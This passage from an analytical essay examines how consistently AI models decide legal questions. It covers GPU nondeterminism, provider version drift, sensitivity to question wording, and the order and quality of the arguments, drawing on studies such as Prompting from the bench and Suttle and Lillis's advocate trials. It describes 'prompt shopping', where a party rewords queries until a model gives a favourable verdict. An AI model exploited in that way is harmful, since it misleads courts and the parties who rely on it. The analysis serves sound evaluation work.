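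Hardware can also affect a model's responses. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that responses differ with the number and version of GPUs, as well as with batch size. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had already suspected that calls to the same model might go to servers with slightly different hardware or varying loads, but they could not check either suspicion on commercial systems. The suspicion about loads fits He's account.

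A rounding difference is tiny, so it changes the text only when two candidate words are almost tied. He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, for 1,000 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Once two answers differ by a word, the model is continuing two different texts, and further near-ties can add more differences. The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

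How an answer describes Feynman's birthplace matters little, but a legal analysis of several hundred words also contains many near-ties between possible next tokens, and some may come just before the passage on how much weight the state's privacy interest deserves. Models that reason at length before answering encounter more near-ties. The study of numerical sources found the problem especially pronounced in these reasoning models, where small differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought.

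This explanation makes the ranking in the table harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 may have been steadier than GPT-4o because it favored one side more strongly on most questions, or because Anthropic's servers happened to vary less during the experiment. Either would lower the count of unstable questions, and researchers can't tell the two apart using calls through a commercial service.

### Making the calculation repeatable

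Horace He made the order of addition independent of the batch. He rewrote the three kinds of operation in which a model adds up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that relates each word to the ones before it). For matrix multiplication he used one fixed arrangement for every batch size, which reduced speed by about 20%. Attention was harder because a long text has to be split into pieces to keep the chip busy, and the usual software changes the size of the pieces with the load. He fixed the size and let the number of pieces vary, so a text of 1,000 entries always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

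With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, added the method to it.

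A court or company that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore get exactly repeatable answers if it accepts slower ones. It has to keep the hardware and software fixed, because He's method may give a different result on a different GPU or a later version of the software. Customers of a commercial service depend on the provider to install the method.

Exact repeatability also solves only part of the legal problem, because a perfectly repeatable model can still change its verdict when someone rewords the question. It mainly helps with auditing, since a losing party's lawyer could rerun the exact prompt and confirm that the system produced that decision.

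### Models of late 2025 and 2026

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study first circulated in January 2025, and Suttle and Lillis cite it as a 2026 publication. No one appears to have published a rerun of all 500 questions on newer models. The closest is Suttle and Lillis's test of models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on five of the American questions and ten new ones, written by the same method from English and Irish split decisions. Their main experiment changed the arguments from trial to trial, so it didn't measure consistency on an identical question. When they left the arguments out, the 2025 models were between 71% and 97% consistent.

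On more routine legal work, newer models look steadier. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models label legal documents and repeated each request. In one set-up, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each changed the label in 4 of 90 comparisons between repeats, or 4.4%. In two other set-ups, Gemini changed it in 6 and 9 of 90. Gemini gave the same label in all twelve responses for 25 of the 30 items, but that label was wrong for four of the 25. These figures count pairs of answers that disagree, while the 2024 figures count questions with any disagreement in 20 runs. The 2024 standard is much stricter, so the two sets of figures can't be used to measure how much models have improved.

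The other recent evidence comes from models that grade or classify text outside law, and the results vary a good deal. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge each of 774 inputs eight times, with no changes between repeats, and the verdicts were unanimous for 91% of the inputs. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on items selected because they were likely to be uncertain. The rate at which verdicts changed ranged from 2% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 9% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. Those rates are averages over identical repeats and two trivial changes, adding a random string to the instructions and swapping the order of two arguments.

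*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) found much less stability in four Claude models that took part in security checks on code. Over ten runs, the most common verdict made up only about 81% of the results, and 83% for Opus 4.8. Each run involved a longer process than a single judgment, so some of the variation may have arisen before the verdict. The same model looked very steady in one study and fairly unsteady in another, which is a good reason not to quote a single stability figure for any model.

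Some of these differences arise because some questions are closer than others. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used model judges with fixed versions to check claims that one model writes better answers than another, and repeated each check ten times. On one benchmark, all four judges confirmed in every rerun that Claude Opus 4.5 beats Llama 4 Maverick, a model from another company. When the opponent was Opus 4.1, the previous model in the same line, one judge confirmed the claim every time, but the other three confirmed it in only four or five of the ten reruns. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two models chosen for their nearly equal quality, and 21% of the individual outcomes changed on an identical rerun. The prompts whose outcomes never changed were those where one model plainly won.

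*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) could measure directly how close each decision was, because one of its judges, Jev, attaches a probability to each verdict. About 3% of Jev's verdicts on one set of items changed at least once in five passes. All the changes were on items to which Jev gave an average probability between 40% and 60%.

If the same pattern holds for legal questions, current models should answer easy ones very consistently but still change their answers on many questions that divide judges. This is plausible but needs testing on current models with both kinds of question.

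### When the provider changes the model

Even if a model always gives the same answer to a question, the company may replace it with one that answers differently. Requesting a dated version instead of a general name prevents this while that version remains available, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme warn that their results may still not be reproducible because companies develop these systems in private.

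No study seems to have measured how many legal verdicts change when a company replaces one version of a model with the next. Disagreement between rival models gives a rough guide. On the split-decision questions, replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 would have changed the winner about 21% of the time, and replacing Claude with Gemini about 30%. Part of that is run-to-run noise. Two versions from one company probably have more in common than two competitors' models, so the change between versions may well be smaller.

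Drift of this kind can be worse for the people affected than random variation. If a new version of the model favors governments slightly more, everyone who challenges a statute after the switch has a lower chance of winning than earlier challengers did. Repeating the question on the same day will not reveal this change.

An organisation can look for drift by running a fixed set of questions many times each and repeating the runs whenever the model changes. It should compare how often each side wins, because single answers can vary even when the model stays the same. If the state won 12 of 20 runs on the Colorado question before a change and 17 of 20 after it, the difference could easily be chance. A similar rise across a hundred questions about state power would be hard to explain by chance.

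A legal service also has to know which version of a model answered. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used the name "jev-latest" and didn't record which version replied. The researchers could largely infer it from a separate test on the same day, in which all 2,250 requests reported the same version. A legal service that stored only the general name couldn't tell a client whether last month's answer and this month's came from the same version.

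## Rewording the question

Much of the research on how the wording of a legal question affects a model's answer responds to two questions asked by Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024) raised the question of whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom asked chatbots, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?", and discussed the replies in a concurring opinion, which gives one judge's views and does not bind other courts. In *United States v. Deleon*, the issue was whether someone who threatens a person with a gun has "physically restrained" them, and Newsom asked the same kind of question about that phrase.

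American judges often give a disputed word the meaning that ordinary speakers would give it. Newsom thought models could help to find that meaning because they learn from so much everyday English. Brandon Waldon and colleagues tested a separate question, whether the answers to Newsom's own two queries stay the same when the wording changes slightly. *Prompting from the bench* recounts that they easily brought out the opposite judgment by making small edits to each query, chosen for that purpose. Because they were looking for edits that worked, their result shows that a user can reach the opposite answer, but it doesn't show how often an innocent rewording would produce it.

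In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued that models could help courts read contracts, and that a method need not be perfectly accurate to be useful if it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. Their evidence on wording was limited to five contract scenarios with 20 machine-written paraphrases each. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein replied in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that models are not yet fit for judicial chambers, partly because their answers are not always consistent or reproducible. They also argued that no experiment can show a model's reading to be correct, because there is no agreed answer to compare it with, though this objection does not affect tests of stability.

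### Two thousand paraphrases of five contracts

Jonathan Choi retested Arbel and Hoffman's five scenarios with 2,000 paraphrases of each instead of 20. He had Claude 3.5 rewrite the whole scenario, including the question and the disputed term, and then measured how strongly a model favoured one of two answers. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, he concluded that the judgments depended heavily on the wording, the model and the method of extracting an answer from the output.

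Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, object that Choi reported how widely the probabilities spread, but not how often the verdict changed. The size of the spread doesn't show how often the verdict changes. Suppose a model's probability of finding for the tenant ranges from 60% to 95% across the paraphrases of a lease. The spread is wide, but the tenant is the more likely winner under every wording. If the probability ranges only from 47% to 53%, the spread is narrow, but the more likely winner depends on the wording.

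Working from Choi's published figures, they estimate that GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, changed its verdict on at most 1.8% of the rephrasings in one scenario and 3.0% in another. The estimate is 2% to 9% in a third scenario, and 28% to 52% and 31% to 47% in the remaining two. If 28% of wordings lead to one verdict and 72% to the other, two lawyers who each pick a wording at random will get opposite verdicts 40% of the time.

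These estimates warrant some caution because Arbel and Hoffman have not published the calculation and are defending their own earlier claim. Even by these estimates, the model was unstable on two of the five contracts. All five scenarios come from heavily contested appeals, so the results provide little evidence about routine contracts. They do fit the pattern in repeated runs, where close questions produce most of the changes.

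Choi's numbers may also overstate the effect of wording, because Claude's paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning as well as the style. If one of them replaced "landscaping" with "garden work", a different answer about the trampoline could be sensible. The result also depends on the measure. For one scenario, Arbel and Hoffman calculate that the verdict would change on at least 28% of rephrasings based on the probabilities of the model's possible first words, but on at most 3.5% based on Choi's other measure of confidence. These estimates differ by a factor of at least eight, so neither is a trustworthy measure of how often rewording changes the verdict.

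Arbel and Hoffman add that people disagree at least as much as the models do. They draw on a study in which Choi asked people and models ordinary-meaning questions, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. By their calculation, the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the average human answer. The three models, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were between 19.7 and 24.1 points from it. This doesn't really answer the complaint that a single model changes its answer when someone rephrases the question, because it measures how far each respondent is from the average human answer. To compare people's sensitivity to wording with the models', researchers would have to ask the same people the same question in several forms.

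Their own experiment offers more direct evidence of stability. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked models, practising lawyers and lay readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Models recovered the term 88% of the time, lawyers 59% and lay readers about half. Different models under varied prompts tended to give the same answer. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time when it was unusual. But commercially normal terms are easy to predict, so agreement across prompts is expected for them. This agreement is weaker evidence of stability in disputes where both readings are plausible.

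### Nine ways to ask one question

*Prompting from the bench* changes only the form of the question and keeps the facts the same, which avoids loose paraphrases. It uses 138 insurance scenarios based on 46 real-world policy situations. In one, Steve's car policy covers accessories while they are in the car, and an accident damages his GPS navigation system. The researchers illustrate the question forms with a scenario modelled on *Snell*, in which a family successfully sues a contractor called John after their daughter is hurt on a trampoline he installed.

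Every question tells the model to consider how ordinary speakers of English would understand the disputed word. It then ends in one of nine ways, two of which are:

| | Agreement | Agreement with negation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Do you agree with the statement "John is covered by the insurance"? | Do you agree with the following statement: "John is not covered by the insurance"? |
| Verdict if the model answers "yes" | Covered | Not covered |
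| Verdict if the model answers "no" | Not covered | Covered |

Anyone who thinks the policy covers John should answer yes to the question on the left and no to the one on the right. There are seven other forms. Two are direct questions about whether John is covered, one worded with "yes or no" and the other with "no or yes". A third is about whether he is *not* covered. Two more are about whether the model disagrees with each of the two statements. The last two present the verdicts as options A and B, in either order.

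The researchers gave 15 models nine forms of each of 138 scenarios, for a total of 2,070 model-scenario pairs. The model reached the same verdict on all nine forms in only 9 of the 2,070 pairs, and GPT-4 accounted for five of those pairs.

The table's two forms produced very different results. Switching from agreement to agreement with negation moved the share of scenarios in which Llama-70B found coverage by 44 percentage points, and by 46 points in the version with additional training to follow instructions. With 138 scenarios, a 46-point shift means that at least 63 verdicts changed. The true number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Under the negated form, the instruction-trained model overwhelmingly answered "yes", agreeing that the policy did not cover the claim.

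The wording also changed how closely the models' answers tracked those of people. In an earlier study, Waldon and colleagues had collected about 30 human judgments on each scenario, using a single form of the question. *Prompting from the bench* gives each model a score, its probability of "covered" minus its probability of "not covered", and fits a straight line from that score to the share of people who said "covered". R-squared, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the proportion of the variation in the human answers that the line accounts for. GPT-4's highest R-squared was 0.60, on the plain yes-or-no question. The instruction-trained Llama-70B reached 0.52 on that form but only 0.26 on agreement with negation. On one form, the more people thought the policy covered a claim, the less this Llama model favoured coverage.

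Even with the best wording of the question, GPT-4's answers differed considerably from people's. In one scenario, Belinda, a sculptor, fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 overwhelmingly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people agreed. A wide margin in the model's probabilities therefore does not guarantee that its reading is the ordinary one.

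### How much of the effect comes from the test

Counting only unanimous verdicts is a harsh standard, because a scenario fails if even one of its nine forms gets a different verdict. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on at least eight of the nine forms for 68 scenarios, and on at least seven for 125. On average, 7.4 of its nine verdicts agreed, compared with 6.1 across all 15 models and about 5.7 for nine tosses of a fair coin. The models therefore differed greatly, and GPT-4 was much steadier than its count of unanimous verdicts suggests. Still, nearly a fifth of its verdicts went against its majority verdict for the scenario, which is far too many for a judge to rely on one wording.

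Some of the weakest models probably weren't interpreting the policies at all. A model that says "yes" to every yes-or-no question and always picks option A will split five to four on every scenario, because "yes" means "covered" in four forms and "not covered" in three, and option A means "covered" in one form and "not covered" in another. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model fit this pattern almost exactly, splitting five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios. A lawyer can learn very little from its verdicts about how rewording affects a model that can follow the question.

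Several of the forms are also hard for people. One asks whether the reader disagrees with the statement that John is not covered, and many readers would have to work through the double negative slowly to see what "yes" means. The researchers acknowledge this, and included the form partly to see whether models could handle it. But nobody asked people all nine versions, so we can't say how much more consistent their answers would have been than the models'.

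The researchers checked whether a few bad forms caused the result. Four of the nine produced 67% of all dissenting verdicts: the two that ask about disagreement, agreement with negation, and the version with "covered" as option A. Leaving those four out raised the share of unanimous results from under 1% to 33%. Five coin tosses would all match about 6% of the time, so the remaining five forms agree more often than chance would predict. But this test is generous, because the researchers removed the worst forms after seeing the results, and the verdict still depended on the form in two-thirds of cases.

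A model that answers incorrectly when a question contains a negative may be misreading the question, not reconsidering what the policy covers. The reversed relationship with human answers suggests misreading, because we would expect it from a model that ignores the word "not". The effect on a policyholder is the same either way, but the difference matters to someone trying to fix the problem, because plain questions would prevent misreading but would not help with an ambiguous policy.

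Another possible weakness is that the models had to answer immediately. Each prompt was designed to make the next word a yes, a no or a choice of option, and the verdict was whichever answer had the higher probability as the first token. Unlike repeated sampling, this method shows how close the decision was in a single calculation. It also removes most of the run-to-run noise, at least for the models that researchers can run on their own machines. Scher (2025), in *The Risks of Generative Interpretation*, uses the same kind of internal probabilities to test whether GPT-4 Turbo can detect ambiguity in eight federal appeals cases.

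The disadvantage is that the first word may not match the model's full reply. Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment in which the two disagreed more than 60% of the time. The problem was most obvious in the weakest models here. On the plain yes-or-no question, the smallest untuned Llama model never gave either verdict a probability above 29%, so at least 42% of the probability always went to other words. Its "verdict" was whichever of the two answers was more likely, even though both were unlikely. But when the researchers compared their method with a manual reading of the models' written output, they found the first token more robust.

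Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this criticism in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks outside law with twelve prompt templates. They found that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts came from crude scoring, which either compared the probabilities of fixed answers or rejected correct answers phrased in unexpected words. Crude scoring probably explains part of the insurance results too, but it seems unlikely to explain all of them, because scoring is unlikely to miss a correct answer when a question has only two possible verdicts.

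### Models that reason before answering

*Prompting from the bench* deliberately used models with little post-training, except for GPT-4. Newsom had argued that models get a feel for ordinary usage from an enormous amount of text, so the paper tested what that text provides without much further engineering. Its results are good evidence against his argument, but they don't show how much wording matters to a model that can write out its reasoning first.

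Dawson Petersen, with two of the same researchers, ran the most relevant follow-up in 2026. They tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, with and without reasoning, on materials based on the same insurance scenarios, and collected new human answers for comparison. *Prompting from the bench* reports that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to prompt changes but still did not match human judgments well. The study used fewer question forms, so its results do not show how GPT-5 would do on all nine.

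This improvement makes sense because a model that must answer in one word has no room to work out that "no, I don't disagree" means John is covered. With reasoning, it can first decide whether the policy covers him and then work out which answer the question requires. This should remove most errors caused by awkward grammar. It may help less when the policy could fairly be read either way, because the reasoning can then reach either conclusion, as it did in the repeated runs of split appeals.

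People with legal problems rarely ask in double negatives, but they do leave out legal vocabulary and write while upset. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* tests the effect of such wording with questions from LegalBench, a large collection of legal tasks. It compares the original expert wording with a calm rewrite in lay language and a distressed version of that rewrite, keeping the instructions and scoring unchanged. The effect varied by area of law and among the three frontier models, one of which was almost completely robust. That result is encouraging, but a lawyer can't assume that another model is equally robust. The comparison also requires care, because a rewrite in lay language can easily lose a fact that matters.

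Reasoning models can still be influenced by things the law would ignore. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, including reasoning models, on a large set of constitutional arguments. The models labelled fewer than 70% of 196,000 items correctly, and logically irrelevant features of the reasoning heavily influenced them. Some medium-sized models without extended reasoning did better than the open reasoning models. The study did not specifically test rewording, so it does not contradict the GPT-5 result, but it is a reason not to extend that result to legal reasoning in general.

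On present evidence, rewording affects newer models less than older ones, probably much less when the question's grammar is what makes it difficult. The direct evidence for this in law comes from one model and one type of insurance problem. A useful next test would be to give current reasoning models Choi's contested contracts, have lawyers check the paraphrases, and run each version enough times to measure how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

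### Prompt shopping

When a user has a stake in the answer, average sensitivity to wording matters less than whether any wording produces a favourable answer. In prompt shopping, a party rewords the question until the model gives the answer it wants, and shows the court only that exchange. An insurer could ask whether the model agrees that John is not covered, while the policyholder could ask whether he is, and each could present the reply as the view of a neutral machine. In the insurance study, the nine forms of the question produced both verdicts in 2,061 of 2,070 cases. Even with GPT-4, a party who tried all nine could have obtained either verdict in 133 of the 138 scenarios.

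A low flip rate gives little protection against a lawyer who tries many wordings. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that, in one scenario, at most 3% of rephrasings changed GPT-4.1's verdict. If the true figure is 3%, 60 of Choi's 2,000 paraphrases support the side that usually loses. A lawyer who tried 20 wordings at random would have a 46% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.97^20), and one who tried 100 would have a 95% chance. In a scenario where 28% of wordings change the verdict, five attempts would succeed about 81% of the time. A lawyer who knew which kinds of phrasing helped would need fewer attempts, and software could generate and test them for almost nothing.

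Lawyers also shop for dictionaries and expert witnesses, and Arbel and Hoffman originally argued that models only have to be harder to misuse than the alternatives. But respectable dictionaries are limited in number and the other side can read the same ones, while a lawyer can try a practically unlimited number of prompts and leave the unsuccessful ones out of the brief.

Arbel and Hoffman rely on the adversarial process and disclosure to control the effect of a prompt's wording. An opponent can run a different wording and show the court that the answer changes, and parties to a contract can agree in advance on the model that a court should consult. The contract would also have to specify the wording, since otherwise each side could try different prompts until one gave the answer it wanted. Testing other wordings also takes money and some technical skill, which a policyholder fighting an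 insurer may not have.

None of these checks operates when a judge asks a model privately. A judge has no client to argue for, but may have a tentative view of the case and might stop asking once the model confirms it. Waldon and colleagues warn that users can easily steer these answers toward their own preconceptions. The same risk arises when an AI agent words its own question about whether an action is legal. Newsom at least published his queries, so others could try different ones, as Waldon and colleagues did.

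## Changing the order and quality of the arguments

In most disputes, a judge hears both sides before deciding, and neither side frames the whole question alone. Lawyers call the right to be heard *audi alteram partem*, Latin for "hear the other side". This right means little unless the judge is open to persuasion, but the result should not depend on which side spoke first or could afford the better advocate.

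Suttle and Lillis ran the most detailed test of how models handle this tension. They used 15 split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. All were hard cases, so good advocacy could plausibly help either side.

### Two advocates and a judge

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as advocates. Each model wrote several arguments for each side of every case, with a limit of 300 words per argument and instructions to stay faithful to the facts. Together they wrote 1,200 arguments. Each trial used a randomly chosen case and one argument for each party, always from different advocates. A judge model then had to decide the case as a court in the case's country would, rather than score the arguments.

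Twenty judge configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, received the same prompts, for about 24,000 trials in all. Because each advocate appeared on either side at random, a judge who paid no attention to the quality of the arguments should have found for each advocate about half the time. Suttle and Lillis call the departure from one half pairwise persuadability:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

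Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won against the other, and n is the number of trials between them. The score equals the stronger advocate's win rate minus 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of its two reasoning allowances, scored 0.233 on its most lopsided pair of advocates, so the stronger advocate won 73% of the trials. That fits 85 wins to 31 in 116 trials, since (85 − 31)/232 = 0.233.

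A party won 73% of the time on average with the stronger advocate and 27% with the weaker one. Exchanging advocates would therefore change a party's chance of winning by about 47 percentage points, which is twice the score.

The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. The rate was between 66% and 79% when Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 was the judge, and between 83% and 91% for the two DeepSeek 3.1 configurations. In most cases the widest gap was between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, an older model, so a party could gain a large advantage just by using a newer model to write its submissions. Suttle told Legal Futures (*Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, 2026) that an overly persuadable judge is a bad judge, and he counts unequal access to justice among the risks.

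Averaged over all six pairings of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 70% of the time. The lower end of that range overstates the influence of advocacy, because the formula counts any lead, including a lucky one, regardless of which advocate is ahead. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge that ignored the advocates would still score about 0.04 on average, equivalent to a 54% win rate for the "stronger" side. All the judges scored well above that, and the researchers' tests show that luck is an unlikely explanation for any of their scores.

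### Better law or better writing

A large advocate effect isn't necessarily a fault. In the Colorado records case, a good advocate might cite *Central Hudson*, which the question leaves out. A judge could give that precedent as her reason for changing her mind, but she couldn't give smooth writing as a reason. So we need to know whether the model judges were responding to the legal content of the arguments or to how well they were written.

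Suttle and Lillis tested whether the weaker advocates were losing because they had missed important points. For half of the arguments, the advocate received only the facts and the legal issue; for the other half, it also received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If missed points were the cause, the summary should have closed much of the gap. Average persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges with the summary, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger allowance was the judge, the win rate in the most lopsided pairing rose from 73% to 75%.

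They then had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself before four judges, with the summary given to only one side. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. The average was 61% for GPT-4o and 54% for GPT-5.1, which makes sense if the weaker model had more to learn from the real lawyers. Only one of the eight results was significant by itself. Eight out of eight would be unlikely by chance if the match-ups were independent, but they share cases and advocates. Legal content seems to matter somewhat, though supplying it did not make up for the weaker advocate's disadvantage.

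Comparing countries gives weaker evidence. Models probably know American law better than Irish law, so a judge that responds to legal substance might be better at telling strong arguments from weak ones in American cases. In 34 of 40 comparisons, judges were more persuadable on the American cases. But the opposite prediction is just as plausible, since a judge that knows little about the law has more reason to rely on the advocates. Splitting the trials three ways also increases the effect of chance. With about 32 trials per pairing, a judge that ignored the advocates would score about 0.07 by chance, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's Irish score was 0.068. With only five cases from each country, the difference may also come from the cases rather than the legal systems.

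Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case, and choose the one more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, barely better than chance (kappa = 0.12). Both graduates, like the model judges, rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated them lowest.

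The model judges were therefore probably responding to something that the graduates did not notice or value. It could be style or a legal point that the graduates underrated. The graduates disagreed so often that their ratings can't show which. Experienced judges would be a better comparison, as Suttle and Lillis say.

Some preferences differed between the judges, so a lawyer who knew which model would decide a case could write to suit it. The side that made more separate points won 55% to 59% of the time before all four Qwen configurations, but only 43% to 45% of the time before Gemini 3 Pro. Opening with a precedent was associated with winning before most judges, but with losing before Gemini 3 Pro and the medium setting of GPT-5.1.

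These patterns do not prove that the number or type of arguments changed the verdict. A party with a strong precedent usually has a strong case, and a party that relies mainly on a statute's purpose may have no better argument. The counts are also rough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the counting, and when two research assistants counted the points in a sample of 50 submissions, they reached the same number only once.

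Style can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI-written debates about detective puzzles and name the culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches with techniques such as jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it accused the right person. Ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six models. The readers were members of the public, and a trained judge might resist jargon better.

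### Reversing the order

To test the effect of order, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments reversed. The winner changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had replaced Gemini 3 Pro by then, and in 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. The other judges were in between.

Some judges had a position bias, meaning that they consistently favoured one place in the order. The paper's text lists eight such configurations, but its table of results supports only seven. The eighth, Gemini, has a p value of 0.743, which is no evidence of bias. Of the other seven, DeepSeek's reasoning model and Qwen3-8B with thinking favoured the first party, while Mistral Small, Magistral, Qwen3-32B with thinking and both settings of Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second. Mistral Small had the strongest bias, with a party winning about 35% of the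 time when its arguments came first and 65% when they came second.

The true number of biased judges is probably higher than seven, because the paper's test is weak for this design. It treats the two runs of each trial as separate observations. But a party that wins in both orders wins once from first place and once from second, so only trials in which the winner changed can reveal a position bias. The published percentages imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger allowance changed 21 of 116 verdicts, and in 18 of those 21 it found for whichever party came second. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.15% of the time. The paper gives this configuration a p value of 0.057 and does not count it as biased. The 116 trials come from just 15 cases, so the changes may cluster in a few of them, but a split of 18 to 3 is still hard to dismiss.

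### Subtracting ordinary variation

Some of these verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. Suttle and Lillis compare the flip rate with each judge's consistency when it decided the cases without arguments, and conclude that reversing the order almost always caused substantially more variation.

However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because consistency is the share of runs that match the usual answer, while the reversal test counts disagreements between pairs of runs. Suppose a judge's average consistency is 90%. If it gives its usual answer 90% of the time in every case, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, by the formula 2q(1−q). If its answers are evenly split in a fifth of the cases and always the same in the rest, two runs will disagree only 10% of the time. An average consistency of q is therefore compatible with any disagreement rate between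 1−q and 2q(1−q).

The table applies this range to nine of the 20 configurations. The third and fourth columns were calculated from the published results and do not appear in the paper. The last column is based on an assumed 116 trials per judge, which fits the published percentages.

| Judge | Winner changed on reversal | Expected from noise alone | Changes favouring first party / second party |
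| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger allowance | 11% | 8–15% | 8 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, smaller allowance | 11% | 11–20% | 8 / 5 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 14% | 11–20% | 11 / 5 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 7–13% | 11 / 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger allowance | 18% | 3–6% | 3 / 18 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 20% | 12–21% | 6 / 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 23% | 10–18% | 3 / 24 |
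| Magistral | 38% | 29–41% | 11 / 33 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28–40% | 35 / 32 |

Reversing the order of the arguments changed more verdicts than expected from the baseline in 15 of the 20 configurations. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it changed at least three times as many as expected. In the other five configurations, the share of changed verdicts was within the range that noise alone could produce. These were both settings of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 with low reasoning, Qwen3-32B without thinking, and Magistral.

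The direction of the changes also matters, because noise should not favour either position. Magistral found for the second party in 33 of its 44 changed verdicts, so order clearly affected it even though its total number of changes was unremarkable. Qwen3-32B shows the same pattern more weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the low setting of GPT-5.1 are the only judges for which order may have had no effect.

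The baseline is a weak point because a model may be very consistent when given only the facts and much less so when also given two well-made arguments, which could turn an easy decision into a close one. In that case, noise explains more of the changes than the table suggests. A strong argument could also make the model's decisions more consistent. Rerunning each prompt with the arguments in their original order would show which happens, and the crossed design of Feng and colleagues includes such repeats. Even with these repeats, the test could not separate the effect of the order of the arguments from that of the order of the parties' names in the final question, because Suttle and Lillis reversed both together.

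### Why a weak judge can look independent

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability of any judge, between 0.08 and 0.09, but the reversal test suggests that this reflects near-random decisions rather than a stable view of each case. The winner changed in about 67 of 116 trials. Tossing a coin for every decision would change about 58 on average, and 67 is within the normal range of variation. The changes also went almost equally to the first party and the second.

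A judge has to recognise the stronger argument before that argument can persuade it. A judge that can't tell the arguments apart will find for each advocate about half the time, and so get the same low score as one that weighs them carefully and decides on the law. Suttle and Lillis checked for this in the individual cases, where a judge with a preference should find for the same party in most trials, whichever advocate represents that party. The large commercial models had a significant preference in 73% to 87% of the 15 cases, compared with 40% to 53% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. That model was among the easiest to sway when given an argument from only one side.

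*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern outside law, when models judged claims about Covid and the climate with help from an adviser. GPT-4o did better with a strong adviser than with a weak one, while Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was swayed equally by both.

This also explains why size and reasoning don't predict persuadability well. Larger commercial models were usually less persuadable than smaller ones in the same family, but Qwen3-8B was less persuadable than Qwen3-32B. More reasoning lowered persuadability in five of six comparisons for the large commercial models, but often raised it for smaller ones. A small model that reasons for longer may become better at identifying which argument is stronger. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so they are suggestive at best.

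Suttle and Lillis don't propose a correct level of persuadability, and there may not be one. A court or agency choosing a model should count a low score in its favor only if the model also keeps its verdict when the order of the arguments is reversed.

### Other tests of order and advocacy

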